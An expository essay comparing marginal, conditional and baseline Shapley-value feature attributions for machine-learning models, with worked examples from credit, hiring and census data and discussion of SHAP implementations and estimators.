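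The reply is less convincing when the question about the mechanism is also a question about inputs. For a person whose two features are both negative, the first of the two decision trees tests $x_2$ and returns 2.03 without reading $x_1$. Yet the marginal Shapley values in both trees are −0.195 for $x_1$ and 0.485 for $x_2$. Although the first tree never reads $x_1$, the feature gets a substantial negative share because a negative $x_1$ would lower the expected prediction if $x_2$ were unknown. The TreeSHAP variant that stops at the first missing feature fits the idea of crediting only what the program read. It gives $x_1$ exactly zero in the first tree and 0.058 in the second, which tests $x_1$ first.

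"Which inputs is the output to blame on?" can therefore mean two things. It can mean "How does the output depend on the inputs across their possible values?", and then the trees should get the same answer, since they respond identically to every change. It can also mean "Which inputs did the program consult on this occasion?", and then the order in which a tree tests the inputs matters. Someone who wants to know which of her records the bank looked at is asking the second question. The argument from the meaning of "blame" supports implementation invariance only for the first.

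## Why ignored features should get no credit, and which distribution follows

Marginal and conditional Shapley values both give equivalent programs equal attributions, so defenders of the function-only view also need the dummy axiom to reject conditional values. The case for that axiom rests partly on small examples in which conditional filling credits a feature that plainly does nothing. Janzing and colleagues add a causal argument about what it means to change an input that also implies which distribution to use for the missing features.

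### Credit for a feature that does nothing

The simplest example comes from Janzing and colleagues, where $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the two binary features are always equal. Calculating the attributions for the input (1, 1), where the prediction is 1/2 above average, shows how $x_2$ gets credit.

| Filling | Neither known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
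|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The value functions differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. Conditional filling then averages over the cases where $x_2$ is 1, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of them, so the result is 1. Marginal filling holds $x_2$ at 1 and draws $x_1$ from the whole population, which gives 1/2.

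Under conditional filling, whichever feature comes first raises the value from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/4. Under marginal filling, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing. At the input (0, 0), the conditional shares are −1/4 each, so $x_2$, which the model ignores, gets a nonzero share at both of the inputs that occur. A nonzero conditional Shapley value therefore does not prove that the model depends on the feature.

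Conditional Shapley values can credit an ignored feature even if the features don't vary together across the whole population. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $f(x, y) = y^2$ on data in which $x$ is nearly always 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 equally often. One very rare row has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. The average prediction is about 2.5 and the prediction for the rare row is 25, so conditional Shapley values split the difference of 22.5 equally, giving each feature 11.25. They credit $x$ because $x = 5$ identifies the rare row just as surely as $y = 5$ does, even though $x$ is constant across the common rows and gives no information about $y$ there.

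Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with their linear model of diabetes, which uses body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement but ignores its other seven features. Conditional Shapley values computed from the training data gave the ignored features nonzero attributions, whereas baseline Shapley values gave them zero. This was an ordinary model fitted with standard settings, so the problem isn't confined to invented examples. It's unclear how much of the credit came from real correlations, because conditional attributions also become more equal when few patients have matching values. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten attributions identical. Treating patients with similar values as matches reduced this sensitivity, but the attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be.

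Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explain why such results could mislead someone checking a model for bias. In their example, a moving company's model takes two yes-or-no features of each job applicant, whether they are male and whether they lift well. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The model ignores lifting and recommends every man and no woman. A man who lifts well scores 1, which is 0.1 above average. Marginal filling credits all of this difference to his sex. Conditional filling credits 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, because every good lifter among the applicants is a man. A reader of the conditional attributions would think the model weighed the two features equally, although it used only sex.

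An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine one who has required that a model not use a certain feature. The model doesn't use it, but the feature still gets a sizeable conditional attribution, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it.

### Why Shapley's axioms don't rule this out

Shapley's null-player axiom applies to the value function $v$, so these results only appear to violate it. In the example with two equal features, learning $x_2$ raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1, although changing $x_2$ never changes $f$.

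Janzing and colleagues object that we care whether $f$ depends on the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi likewise distinguish the function being explained from the function used in the Shapley formula, and they want the axioms to hold for the first.

One reason to adopt the axiom that features $f$ ignores get no credit is that, without it, the credit for a feature the model uses depends on which ignored features are included. Suppose we extend the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with more ignored inputs, all copies of $x_1$. Under conditional filling, the first feature added gets the whole 1/2, and each feature is equally likely to be first. With nine ignored copies, $x_1$ gets 1/20, although it still determines the output by itself. Under marginal filling, it gets 1/2 however many ignored features we add.

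This dependence on the list also explains a result that Sundararajan and Najmi present as a failure of linearity. They add a model that returns $x$ to the one that returns $y^2$. The combined model predicts 30 for the rare row and about 3.5 on average, so conditional filling gives each feature 13.25. But if we explain the two models separately and list only the feature each one uses, $y$ gets 22.5 from the $y^2$ model and nothing from the $x$ model.

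Linearity holds if every explanation includes both features. Then $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, where $x$ and $y$ split the gap of 4 equally, for a total of 13.25. The mismatch arises only because the separate explanations left out the ignored features. It can matter in practice for ensembles of decision trees, which average the outputs of many trees that may each use only a few features. Sundararajan and Najmi report large mismatches of this kind for an ensemble of just two shallow trees fitted to the diabetes data.

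A defender of conditional values can answer that these values measure what each feature adds to a given body of information, so they should depend on what else is in it. That answer is coherent, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that the attribution describes the model.

Conditional filling can also give a misleading sign to a feature that the model does use. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, $f(x, y) = 100x + y$, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but the conditional share of $y$ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). When $y$ is 0, $x$ must be 1, so $y$ gets credit for part of the much larger effect of $x$. Someone who saw only these shares might conclude that a higher $y$ lowers the prediction. The marginal shares of $y$ at the same two inputs are −2/3 and 1/3, which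 match the direction of its effect.

### From changed inputs to the marginal distribution

Janzing and colleagues base their positive argument only on causation inside the computer. They start by distinguishing a person's true features, $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_n$, from the model's inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, which normally have the same values.

The true features may influence one another or share causes in any way. Each true feature determines its own input, and the inputs determine the output, $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_n)$. No input affects another. Typing a new figure into the income field, for example, doesn't change the debt field.

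Suppose we set the inputs in $S$ to the applicant's values $x_S$ and want to know the average output. We can't find it by averaging the outputs for people whose inputs in $S$ already equal $x_S$. Those people also tend to have unusual values for the other inputs, because the true features are related. For example, the average output among low-income applicants reflects their debts as well as their incomes, a problem statisticians call confounding.

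Pearl's backdoor formula is a standard correction for confounding. It requires a set of variables that the intervention doesn't affect and that blocks every indirect route linking $X_S$ to $Y$ through common causes. Here, any such route runs from $X_S$ back to the true features and can reach $Y$ only through the remaining inputs, $X_{\bar S}$. The remaining inputs therefore block them all, and the formula averages over their ordinary distribution:

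$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S}]\; p(x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S}$$

If we replaced $p(x_{\bar S})$ with $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, we would be back at the ordinary conditional expectation, confounding included. The last step uses the fact that the model computes $Y$ from its inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S}]$ is just $f(x_S, x_{\bar S})$. The right-hand side becomes

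$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad X_{\bar S} \sim p(x_{\bar S})$$

which is the value function for marginal Shapley values.

When researchers apply the backdoor formula to the outside world, they have to estimate the inner expectation from data, which they can't do for combinations of values that never occur. In feature attribution, they can run the model on any combination, although critics doubt that its outputs on impossible inputs are informative.

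The derivation relies on only one causal fact, that the inputs cause the output. It doesn't matter whether low income leads to debt, debt leads to low income or illness leads to both. The predicted attribute may even cause the features. For example, a disease causes a patient's symptoms, but when a program predicts the disease, the symptoms entered on the form cause its output. People can therefore compute marginal values without knowing how the features came about, whereas an attribution based on interventions in the world requires that knowledge.

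We can also avoid needing a causal account of the features by assuming that none of them causes another. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) do this in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, attributing all correlation between features to unknown outside variables. If the assumption holds for a given population, changing someone's actual income leaves her debt unchanged, just as changing the income field does. They acknowledge that the assumption loses some generality. They also point out that the distinction between inputs and true features serves a similar purpose. That distinction has the advantage of requiring no claim about the world.

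The derivation proves that marginal filling is the right way to find out what happens to the output when we change some of the inputs, but it can't prove that an attribution should answer that question. Someone who wants to know what we can infer about an applicant's score from her income can accept every step and still use the conditional expectation.

Janzing and colleagues wanted to discourage programmers from bringing the SHAP package's marginal values closer to conditional ones. They report in a footnote that the package's explainer for tree models has since changed in line with their argument.

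### What the dummy axiom leaves open

The dummy axiom alone doesn't select the marginal distribution. Merrick and Taly consider every value function of the form

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

in which $D$ is a distribution of reference inputs that stays the same whichever features are known. They prove that an ignored feature gets zero for any choice of $D$. The reason is that when feature $i$ joins the known features, each filled-in input changes in feature $i$ alone. If $f$ ignores that feature, no output changes, and neither does the average. Conditional filling doesn't have this form, because its distribution changes with the known values.

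In baseline filling, $D$ contains a single input, and in marginal filling, $D$ is the population. Another choice, the product of marginals, draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution, which also breaks the links among the missing features. A uniform distribution can also be used, with every feature drawn uniformly from its range. Merrick and Taly compare four conventions on the moving company's men-only model and on a second model, which recommends only men who lift well. The attributions are again for a man who lifts well.

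| Missing features drawn from | Men-only model: sex | Men-only model: lifting | Second model: sex | Second model: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Joint marginal distribution | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Product of marginals | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All three choices of $D$ give lifting zero credit in the men-only model, but almost all their other results differ. For the second model, the average score under the joint distribution is 0.5, the proportion of applicants who are men and lift well. Under the product of marginals, 90% of the imaginary applicants are male and 50% lift well, independently of each other, so the average is 0.45. The shares therefore add up to 0.55 instead of 0.5.

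The gap can be larger. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The average prediction is 0.5 under the joint distribution, so the attributions at (1, 1) sum to 0.5. Under the product of marginals, the average is 0.25, so they sum to 0.75.

The backdoor derivation yields the joint distribution of the remaining inputs, because setting the inputs in $S$ leaves the others as they were, including any dependence among them. The product of marginals would require a second intervention that shuffles the remaining inputs independently of each other, which isn't part of the question about changing the inputs in $S$.

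### Quantitative Input Influence

Both of these papers attribute the product of marginals to an earlier method. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, introduced a family of measures for testing a decision system from the outside, and Janzing and colleagues say they already had all the main ideas of the causal argument, at least implicitly. The moving company example is originally theirs. In their version, an analyst sees that a hiring program approves 20% of women. He replaces the gender entry of every woman with a random value, and the number of women approved stays the same. When he does the same with the entry for lifting ability, the number approved rises. He concludes that the program uses lifting ability and not gender, although the two are correlated. The difference matters legally because a moving company may be able to defend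 a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

Changing one entry at a time often isn't enough to reveal a feature's influence. Suppose a program approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either entry alone makes no difference, but changing both does. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people using an income classifier trained on American census data. For more than half of them, no single feature had any influence on the outcome. Datta and colleagues therefore measure the influence of sets of features and combine the results with the Shapley value.

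Once several entries change together, it matters whether the new values come from a joint distribution or from separate ones. The formula in the 2016 paper uses the joint distribution. The influence of a set $S$ on the output for a person $x$ is the amount by which the output falls, on average, when the entries in $S$ take random values:

$$\iota(S) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{\bar S}, U_S)\bigr], \qquad U_S \sim p(x_S)$$

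Its procedure for estimating this quantity also copies all the entries in $S$ from the same row of data. The other reading may come from a later remark in the paper that the interventions are "drawn independently from the priors of the given input". For a single feature, the two readings are the same. For sets, the formula is the marginal calculation in reverse. It starts with the complete input and randomises features, instead of starting with none and revealing them. Both directions give each feature the same share because the Shapley value averages over all orders. So this Shapley-based measure of influence on an individual's score, as defined in 2016, is the marginal Shapley value.

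The paper allows other interventions. To explain why one applicant fared differently from another, one could set the missing entries to the second applicant's values, which amounts to using a fixed baseline.

Datta and colleagues tested whether simpler measures could detect when a classifier uses a feature. They trained four kinds of classifier on the census data and on a survey of young Americans that recorded arrests, once with gender as an input and once without it. Removing gender hardly changed its correlation with the classifiers' outputs, which was between 0.21 and 0.27 in both cases. Other measures of association also stayed similar, and some rose when gender was removed. The average influence of gender was between 0.012 and 0.149 when it was an input and exactly zero when it wasn't.

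The zeros were inevitable, because randomising an input that a program never receives can't change its output. The informative finding is that the association between gender and outcomes differed little between the classifiers that received gender and those that didn't. A zero therefore doesn't show that a classifier's outcomes are unrelated to gender, since the classifiers without gender still produced outcomes correlated with it through other inputs.

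### Are Janzing's experiments circular?

Janzing and colleagues also offer what they call numerical evidence for marginal filling. They use linear models, for which they take the correct attribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. They measure how much the marginal and conditional Shapley values differ from this attribution.

In the first two experiments, the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with randomly chosen correlations. The model ignores one of three features in the first experiment and three of ten in the second. The remaining coefficients are random, and each experiment consists of 1,000 runs. The third experiment uses smartphone sensor recordings of people's activities, with 10,299 records of 561 features. The researchers picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicts one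 of them from the other three, and ran the comparison 1,000 times on randomly chosen records. They judged the marginal values closer to the correct answer in all three experiments. In the first two, the marginal values were most precise for the ignored features.

The result was inevitable, because the answer that the experiments treat as correct is also the formula for a linear model's marginal Shapley values. When the missing features come from their marginal distribution, the value function is

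$$v(S) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin S}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$$

Adding feature $j$ replaces $\alpha_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ with $\alpha_j x_j$ and leaves every other term unchanged, whatever is already in $S$. Any error in the marginal values comes from estimating averages with a finite sample. Ignored features have no such error, because their estimated contribution is zero in every sample.

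The conditional values were equally certain to differ. For two normally distributed features with mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$, working through the formula gives the first feature a conditional share of

$$\alpha_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\alpha_2x_1 - \alpha_1x_2)$$

The experiments count the second term as error. If the model ignores the first feature, so that $\alpha_1 = 0$, that feature's share is $\rho\,\alpha_2x_1/2$. With a correlation of 0.8 and a coefficient of 1 for the other feature, an ignored feature one standard deviation above its mean gets 0.4.

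Janzing and colleagues could reply that their standard doesn't come from Shapley values. A linear model's prediction minus its average is $\sum_j \alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, and each term involves a single input, so one can read the attributions off the model. The equation is correct, but assigning each term wholly to the feature that appears in it assumes that a feature deserves no credit for the information it carries about the others, which is what the two sides disagree about. An experiment can't settle this disagreement unless both sides already accept its standard of correctness.

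The experiments are still useful for measuring how much the two definitions differ. The normally distributed data are better for this because the researchers knew the conditional distribution and could sample from it directly. For the smartphone data, they had to estimate it from nearby records, using a software package's default setting, so part of the measured difference may be estimation error.

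### The population still affects marginal values

Marginal filling works best on the men-only model. Merrick and Taly point out that with the second model, it gives sex 0.05 and lifting 0.45, even though the man in question has both and the model treats them alike, since an applicant needs both. The credit is unequal because being male is common among the applicants and lifting well is less so.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard a similar case as a violation of symmetry. Let $f = X_1 + X_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. $X_1$ is 2 with probability $p$, and $X_2$ is 2 with probability $q$. At the input (2, 2), $X_1$ gets $1 - p$ and $X_2$ gets $1 - q$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the shares are 0.1 and 0.9, even though the model treats the features identically and their values are equal. Conditional filling gives the same result because the features are independent.

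Janzing and colleagues find this result reasonable. The attributions explain why the prediction differs from its average, and a feature value contributes more to that difference when it is far from its own average and nothing when it equals that average. They add that Shapley's symmetry axiom still holds for the value function, which isn't symmetric here. This second point is weak coming from them, because when an ignored feature got credit, they didn't accept that it was enough for an axiom to hold only for the value function.

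Their first point is stronger, and Sundararajan and Najmi's own axiom supports it. For baseline attributions, the axiom requires two features to get equal shares only if their values are equal in both the baseline and the input. With baseline values of 1.9 and 1.1, baseline Shapley values are also 0.1 and 0.9, which the axiom allows. The corresponding condition for a population is that the two features have the same distribution. This holds if $p = q$, and the shares are then equal. Sundararajan and Najmi accept this condition when they discuss averages over random baselines.

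There is also a principled reason to let the population affect the size of an attribution but not give an ignored feature any credit. Merrick and Taly prove that, for any fixed reference distribution, a marginal Shapley value is an average of baseline Shapley values. Each baseline value is a feature's share of the difference between the applicant's score and one other person's score. The population determines whom we compare the applicant with. An ignored feature contributes nothing to any of these differences, so its average share is zero whichever people we choose.

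Averaging can also conceal a feature that the model uses. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained a prediction of 210. The hour of the day had a marginal attribution of 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference hours, the hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature. Some of these attributions were positive and others negative, and they nearly cancelled out in the average.

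*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives a case in which the cancellation is complete. The model is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, and its features have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), the effect of $x_1$ by itself is 0.4 and its half of the joint effect with $x_2$ is −0.4, so its marginal Shapley value is zero. Under marginal filling, then, only features the model uses can get a nonzero share, but a feature it uses can also get zero. Hiabu and colleagues recommend reporting a feature's own effect and its joint effects separately.

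If an attribution should depend only on the function, marginal values are unsuitable because they also depend on the population. Drawing the missing features uniformly from their ranges removes that dependence, and it gives sex and lifting equal shares in the moving company's second model. But it also gives great weight to inputs that are rare in practice. Merrick and Taly used uniform draws to explain why an income model gave a low score to a well-educated person. Nearly all of the attribution, −0.79, went to capital gains. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data, but almost every uniformly drawn reference person had some. The attribution also depends on the chosen ranges, which the function doesn't determine.

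The remaining option is a fixed baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi prefer. Assuming that attributions add up to the difference from the baseline prediction, they argue that baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy five conditions, apart from some technicalities. The first three are linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry, all applied to the model itself. The fourth is that a feature's units and zero point don't affect the attributions. The fifth is demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients satisfy the first four conditions but not the fifth.

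The function doesn't determine the baseline, however, so someone has to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. They suggest that a bank explaining a refusal could pick a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as her age. Her age then gets an attribution of zero, even if the model relies heavily on it.

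## The argument for crediting features by the information they carry

Marginal and baseline Shapley values describe how a model's output changes when someone changes its inputs. Defenders of conditional values are interested in an observer who learns the inputs one at a time without changing them. This observer starts out expecting the average score for a loan applicant and knows the actual score after learning every input. A feature's conditional Shapley value is how much learning it changes the expected score, averaged over all the orders in which the observer could learn the features.

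If credit measures the information a feature carries, a feature the model ignores can deserve credit. If heavy applicants tend to have low incomes, someone who learns that an applicant is heavy should expect a lower score, even though the bank's model never uses weight. A nonzero share for weight correctly reflects that information and misleads only those who take it to mean that the model uses weight.

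### The case for the conditional expectation

Suppose the observer knows only that an applicant has low income. Calculated from the bank's records, the conditional value is then 18 and the marginal value is 30. The conditional value is a better guess at the applicant's score, because its mean squared error among low-income applicants is 256, compared with 400 for the marginal value.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional values because $v(S)$ should resemble the prediction as it looks to someone who knows only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error given those features. They allow that other summaries, such as the conditional median, may also be suitable.

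Conditional values are also consistent from one step to the next. If the observer who expects 18 then learns the applicant's debt, the expectation falls to 10 in four cases out of five and rises to 50 in the fifth, which still averages 18. An observer who started from 30 could predict that learning the debt would lower the figure by 12 points on average. So a well-informed person wouldn't expect 30 at that stage, and the drop from 30 to 10 doesn't measure what such a person learns from the debt.

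Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add an argument about models that give the same outputs on real data. Suppose a person's gender can be calculated exactly from the other inputs. A programmer can then replace gender in the model's formula with that calculation. The new function ignores gender but gives every possible person the same score as before. Gender's marginal share drops to zero, while the conditional shares stay the same, because conditional filling runs the model only on inputs that can occur. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional values reflect a model's dependence on the information in a feature, rather than its algebraic dependence on it.

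They tried something similar with data on 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when they switched the entry for sex. Both networks were 85% accurate, and they made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal credit for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional values were similar for both.

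The drop to zero is unsurprising, since the penalty targeted the response that marginal values measure. Defenders of the function-only view can accept the whole result, because they think an attribution should show that the second network no longer responds to the entry for sex. The experiment demonstrates that conditional values follow the information a feature carries, but there is still disagreement about whether they should.

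Frye and colleagues also work out what conditional values become when a model is as accurate as the data allow. Suppose $f(x)$ is the true probability of an outcome $y$ given all the inputs. Averaging over the missing features then gives the true probability given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \int p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} = p(y \mid x_S)$$

Each feature therefore gets credit for how much it helps predict the outcome itself. To test this, they trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs whether a person had ever taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional values of the single forest that used all ten answers.

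This is useful for learning about drug use, but less useful for inspecting the forest. Two highly accurate models that use different features would have almost the same conditional values, so we could learn little from those values about either model in particular.

Marginal values don't divide up accuracy in this way. In an invented example by Frye and colleagues, a model predicts death from the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment. Sicker patients get more intensive treatment, and treatment slightly lowers the risk of death among equally sick patients. Marginal filling gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as intensive treatment of a mild case. As a result, treatment gets a negative share of the model's accuracy, as if the model would do better without it, while its conditional share is positive.

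### What SHAP defines and what it computes

The SHAP package started from the informational reading. Lundberg and Lee illustrate their definition with a diagram in which the expected prediction moves from the average to the actual output as features become known one by one. They used the conditional expectation as a practical substitute, because most models can't produce an output when inputs are missing.

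Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method they introduced, then replaces the conditional expectation with the marginal one. If the model is also linear, Kernel SHAP can run it just once, with each missing feature set to its average value. Aas, Jullum and Løland divide Kernel SHAP into two parts. The first finds the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to $v(S)$, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each feature is known. The second estimates $v(S)$ by marginal filling. Only the second part assumes independence, so they could replace it and keep the first.

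Kumar and colleagues compare, in a table, how several methods are defined with what they compute. Kernel SHAP and an older sampling method have conditional definitions but compute marginal values. If Kernel SHAP gives weight a share of zero, someone who interprets the output by the definition might conclude that weight carries no information about the score, when the zero means only that changing the weight entry had no effect.

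The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP mixes marginal and conditional values according to the order of the splits, as the two equivalent decision trees showed, although the same table lists it as computing conditional values. In the LSD experiment, its results roughly followed the marginal values, with extra credit for the most predictive answer. Frye and colleagues attribute this to the trees, which tend to split on predictive features first, and to the algorithm, which favours features that come early in a tree.

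Researchers still disagree about which kind of Shapley value is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional formulation standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) points out that recent releases of TreeSHAP compute marginal values by default.

### Estimating the missing features from the known ones

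Conditional values are easiest to compute when one column of a table determines another, as a postcode may determine a region. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model $f = \alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$ in which $X_1$ determines $X_2$ and $X_2$ has a mean of 2.5. At $X_2 = b$, the marginal share of $X_2$ is $\beta(b - 2.5)$. If we fill in $X_2$ from $X_1$ whenever $X_1$ is known, half of that share moves to $X_1$, even if $\alpha$ is zero and the model therefore doesn't use $X_1$. The calculation is only partly conditional, because it draws $X_1$ from the whole population when only $X_2$ is known.

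Most related features don't determine each other, so researchers have to estimate a conditional distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland propose three basic estimators. The simplest treats the features as jointly normal, so the conditional distribution follows from their means and covariances. For example, if two features each have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.8, and the first is 2, then the second has a conditional mean of 1.6 and a conditional variance of 0.36.

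Their second estimator, a Gaussian copula, is for features that aren't normally distributed, such as incomes with a long upper tail. It replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a normal distribution, performs the calculation above, and converts the results back to the original scale. This keeps each feature's own distribution but still assumes that features depend on each other as they would in a joint normal distribution.

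The third estimator, a kernel method, makes no assumption about the form of the distribution. It uses the rows of training data that resemble the applicant on the known features:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$th row and $D_k$ is its distance from the applicant on the features in $S$. The analyst chooses the bandwidth $\sigma$. If it is small, only a few very similar rows count, so the estimate is noisy. If it is large, dissimilar rows count too, which biases the estimate. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, every row counts equally and the result becomes the marginal value, so the choice of $\sigma$ can move the answer from one side of the dispute to the other.

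The kernel method worked well with up to about three known features. With more, few rows were similar enough, and the normal and copula methods did better, so Aas and co-authors combined the approaches. In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021), Aas, Nagler and colleagues later proposed two estimators that use vine copulas, a more flexible family that builds up the dependence among many features from pairs.

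Aas, Jullum and Løland compared Kernel SHAP with their own estimators on a linear model with three normally distributed features. Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all of their estimators once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. They measured accuracy against the true conditional Shapley value, so their test, like the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, can't show which target to choose.

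Frye and his co-authors train neural networks to estimate $v(S)$. One approach trains a generative model to produce realistic values for the missing features from the known ones. The other trains a surrogate network to predict the original model's output from inputs with some features hidden. Since the conditional expectation minimises squared error, a well-trained surrogate returns $v(S)$ directly. They compare the mean squared errors of these estimates with those from marginal filling.

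| Data | Marginal filling | Generative model | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect estimate has some error, because the known features don't fully determine the output. The drug data consist of only ten yes-or-no answers, so Frye and colleagues could compute this minimum error by looking up people with matching answers. The generative model removed about half of the avoidable error, and the surrogate removed nearly all of it. For the other datasets, no one knows the minimum, so we can't tell how much avoidable error is left. One drawback of the surrogate is that analysts have to train a new one for every model they explain, whereas one generative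 model works for every model trained on the same data.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends methods that assume a particular distribution if the analyst can specify that distribution almost correctly. Otherwise it recommends generative models, or regressions similar in form to the model being explained. An analyst therefore needs to know a good deal about the data before choosing an estimator.

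The estimates can also vary from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated conditional estimation for 79 people in a diabetes dataset with eight features. The top-ranked feature sometimes changed between runs, though less often than with marginal Kernel SHAP. The comparison doesn't show that conditional values are inherently steadier, because the conditional runs used 1,000 random samples and the marginal runs used backgrounds of 100 rows.

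An analyst usually can't tell how large the error is in a given case. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, nearly all work on conditional values produces single estimates, and two packages that compute them, shapr and xplainfi, give no confidence intervals with established guarantees. This is a particular problem for ignored features. Their marginal shares are exactly zero, but their estimated conditional shares rarely are, even when the features carry no information. Without a margin of error, an analyst can't tell whether a small share for the applicant's weight reflects a real link or noise.

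### When listing a copy changes the answer

The most serious objection to conditional values is that they depend on which variables the analyst lists, a problem that better estimators can't fix. Kumar and colleagues show this with a duplicated feature. Their formulas hold for any model, and a simple product shows how large the effect can be.

Let $f = A \times B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1, while the average output is 0. Learning only $A$ leaves the expected output at 0, because $B$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The same is true for $B$. The expected output rises to 1 only when both features are known, so they share the credit equally and each gets 1/2.

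If we also list a third variable, $C$, that is an exact copy of $B$ and that the model ignores, the observer needs to know $A$ and either $B$ or $C$. If $A$ comes first, which happens in one third of the orders, the next variable completes the information and gets the credit. If $A$ comes second or third, the observer already has $B$ or $C$, so $A$ completes the information. $A$ therefore gets 2/3, and $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each.

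Adding the copy $C$ lowers the credit for $B$, as one would expect, but it also raises the share of $A$, which is unrelated to $C$. The credit for knowing $B$, counted over both variables that reveal it, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the model added $A$ and $B$ instead of multiplying them, the copy would only split the credit for $B$, and the share of $A$ would not change. The larger disturbance comes from combining duplicated information with an interaction in the model. Under marginal filling, $A$ and $B$ keep 1/2 each and $C$ gets nothing.

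Adding more copies makes the imbalance worse, as the table shows. Its last row lists a different kind of variable, a column $Y$ that contains the model's own output.

| Variables listed | Share of $A$ | Share of $B$ | Share of each added variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | none added |
| $A$, $B$ and one copy of $B$ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| $A$, $B$ and eight copies of $B$ | 9/10 | 1/90 | 1/90 |
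| $A$, $B$ and the output $Y$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A bank could easily have such a column. If it stores last month's scores and an applicant's details haven't changed, her old score reveals her new one exactly. The model never reads the old score, but an analyst who includes it among the features would find that it gets most of the credit for the new one. This is correct as a measure of information, since nothing else is as informative about her new score, but it is useless for explaining why she got that score.

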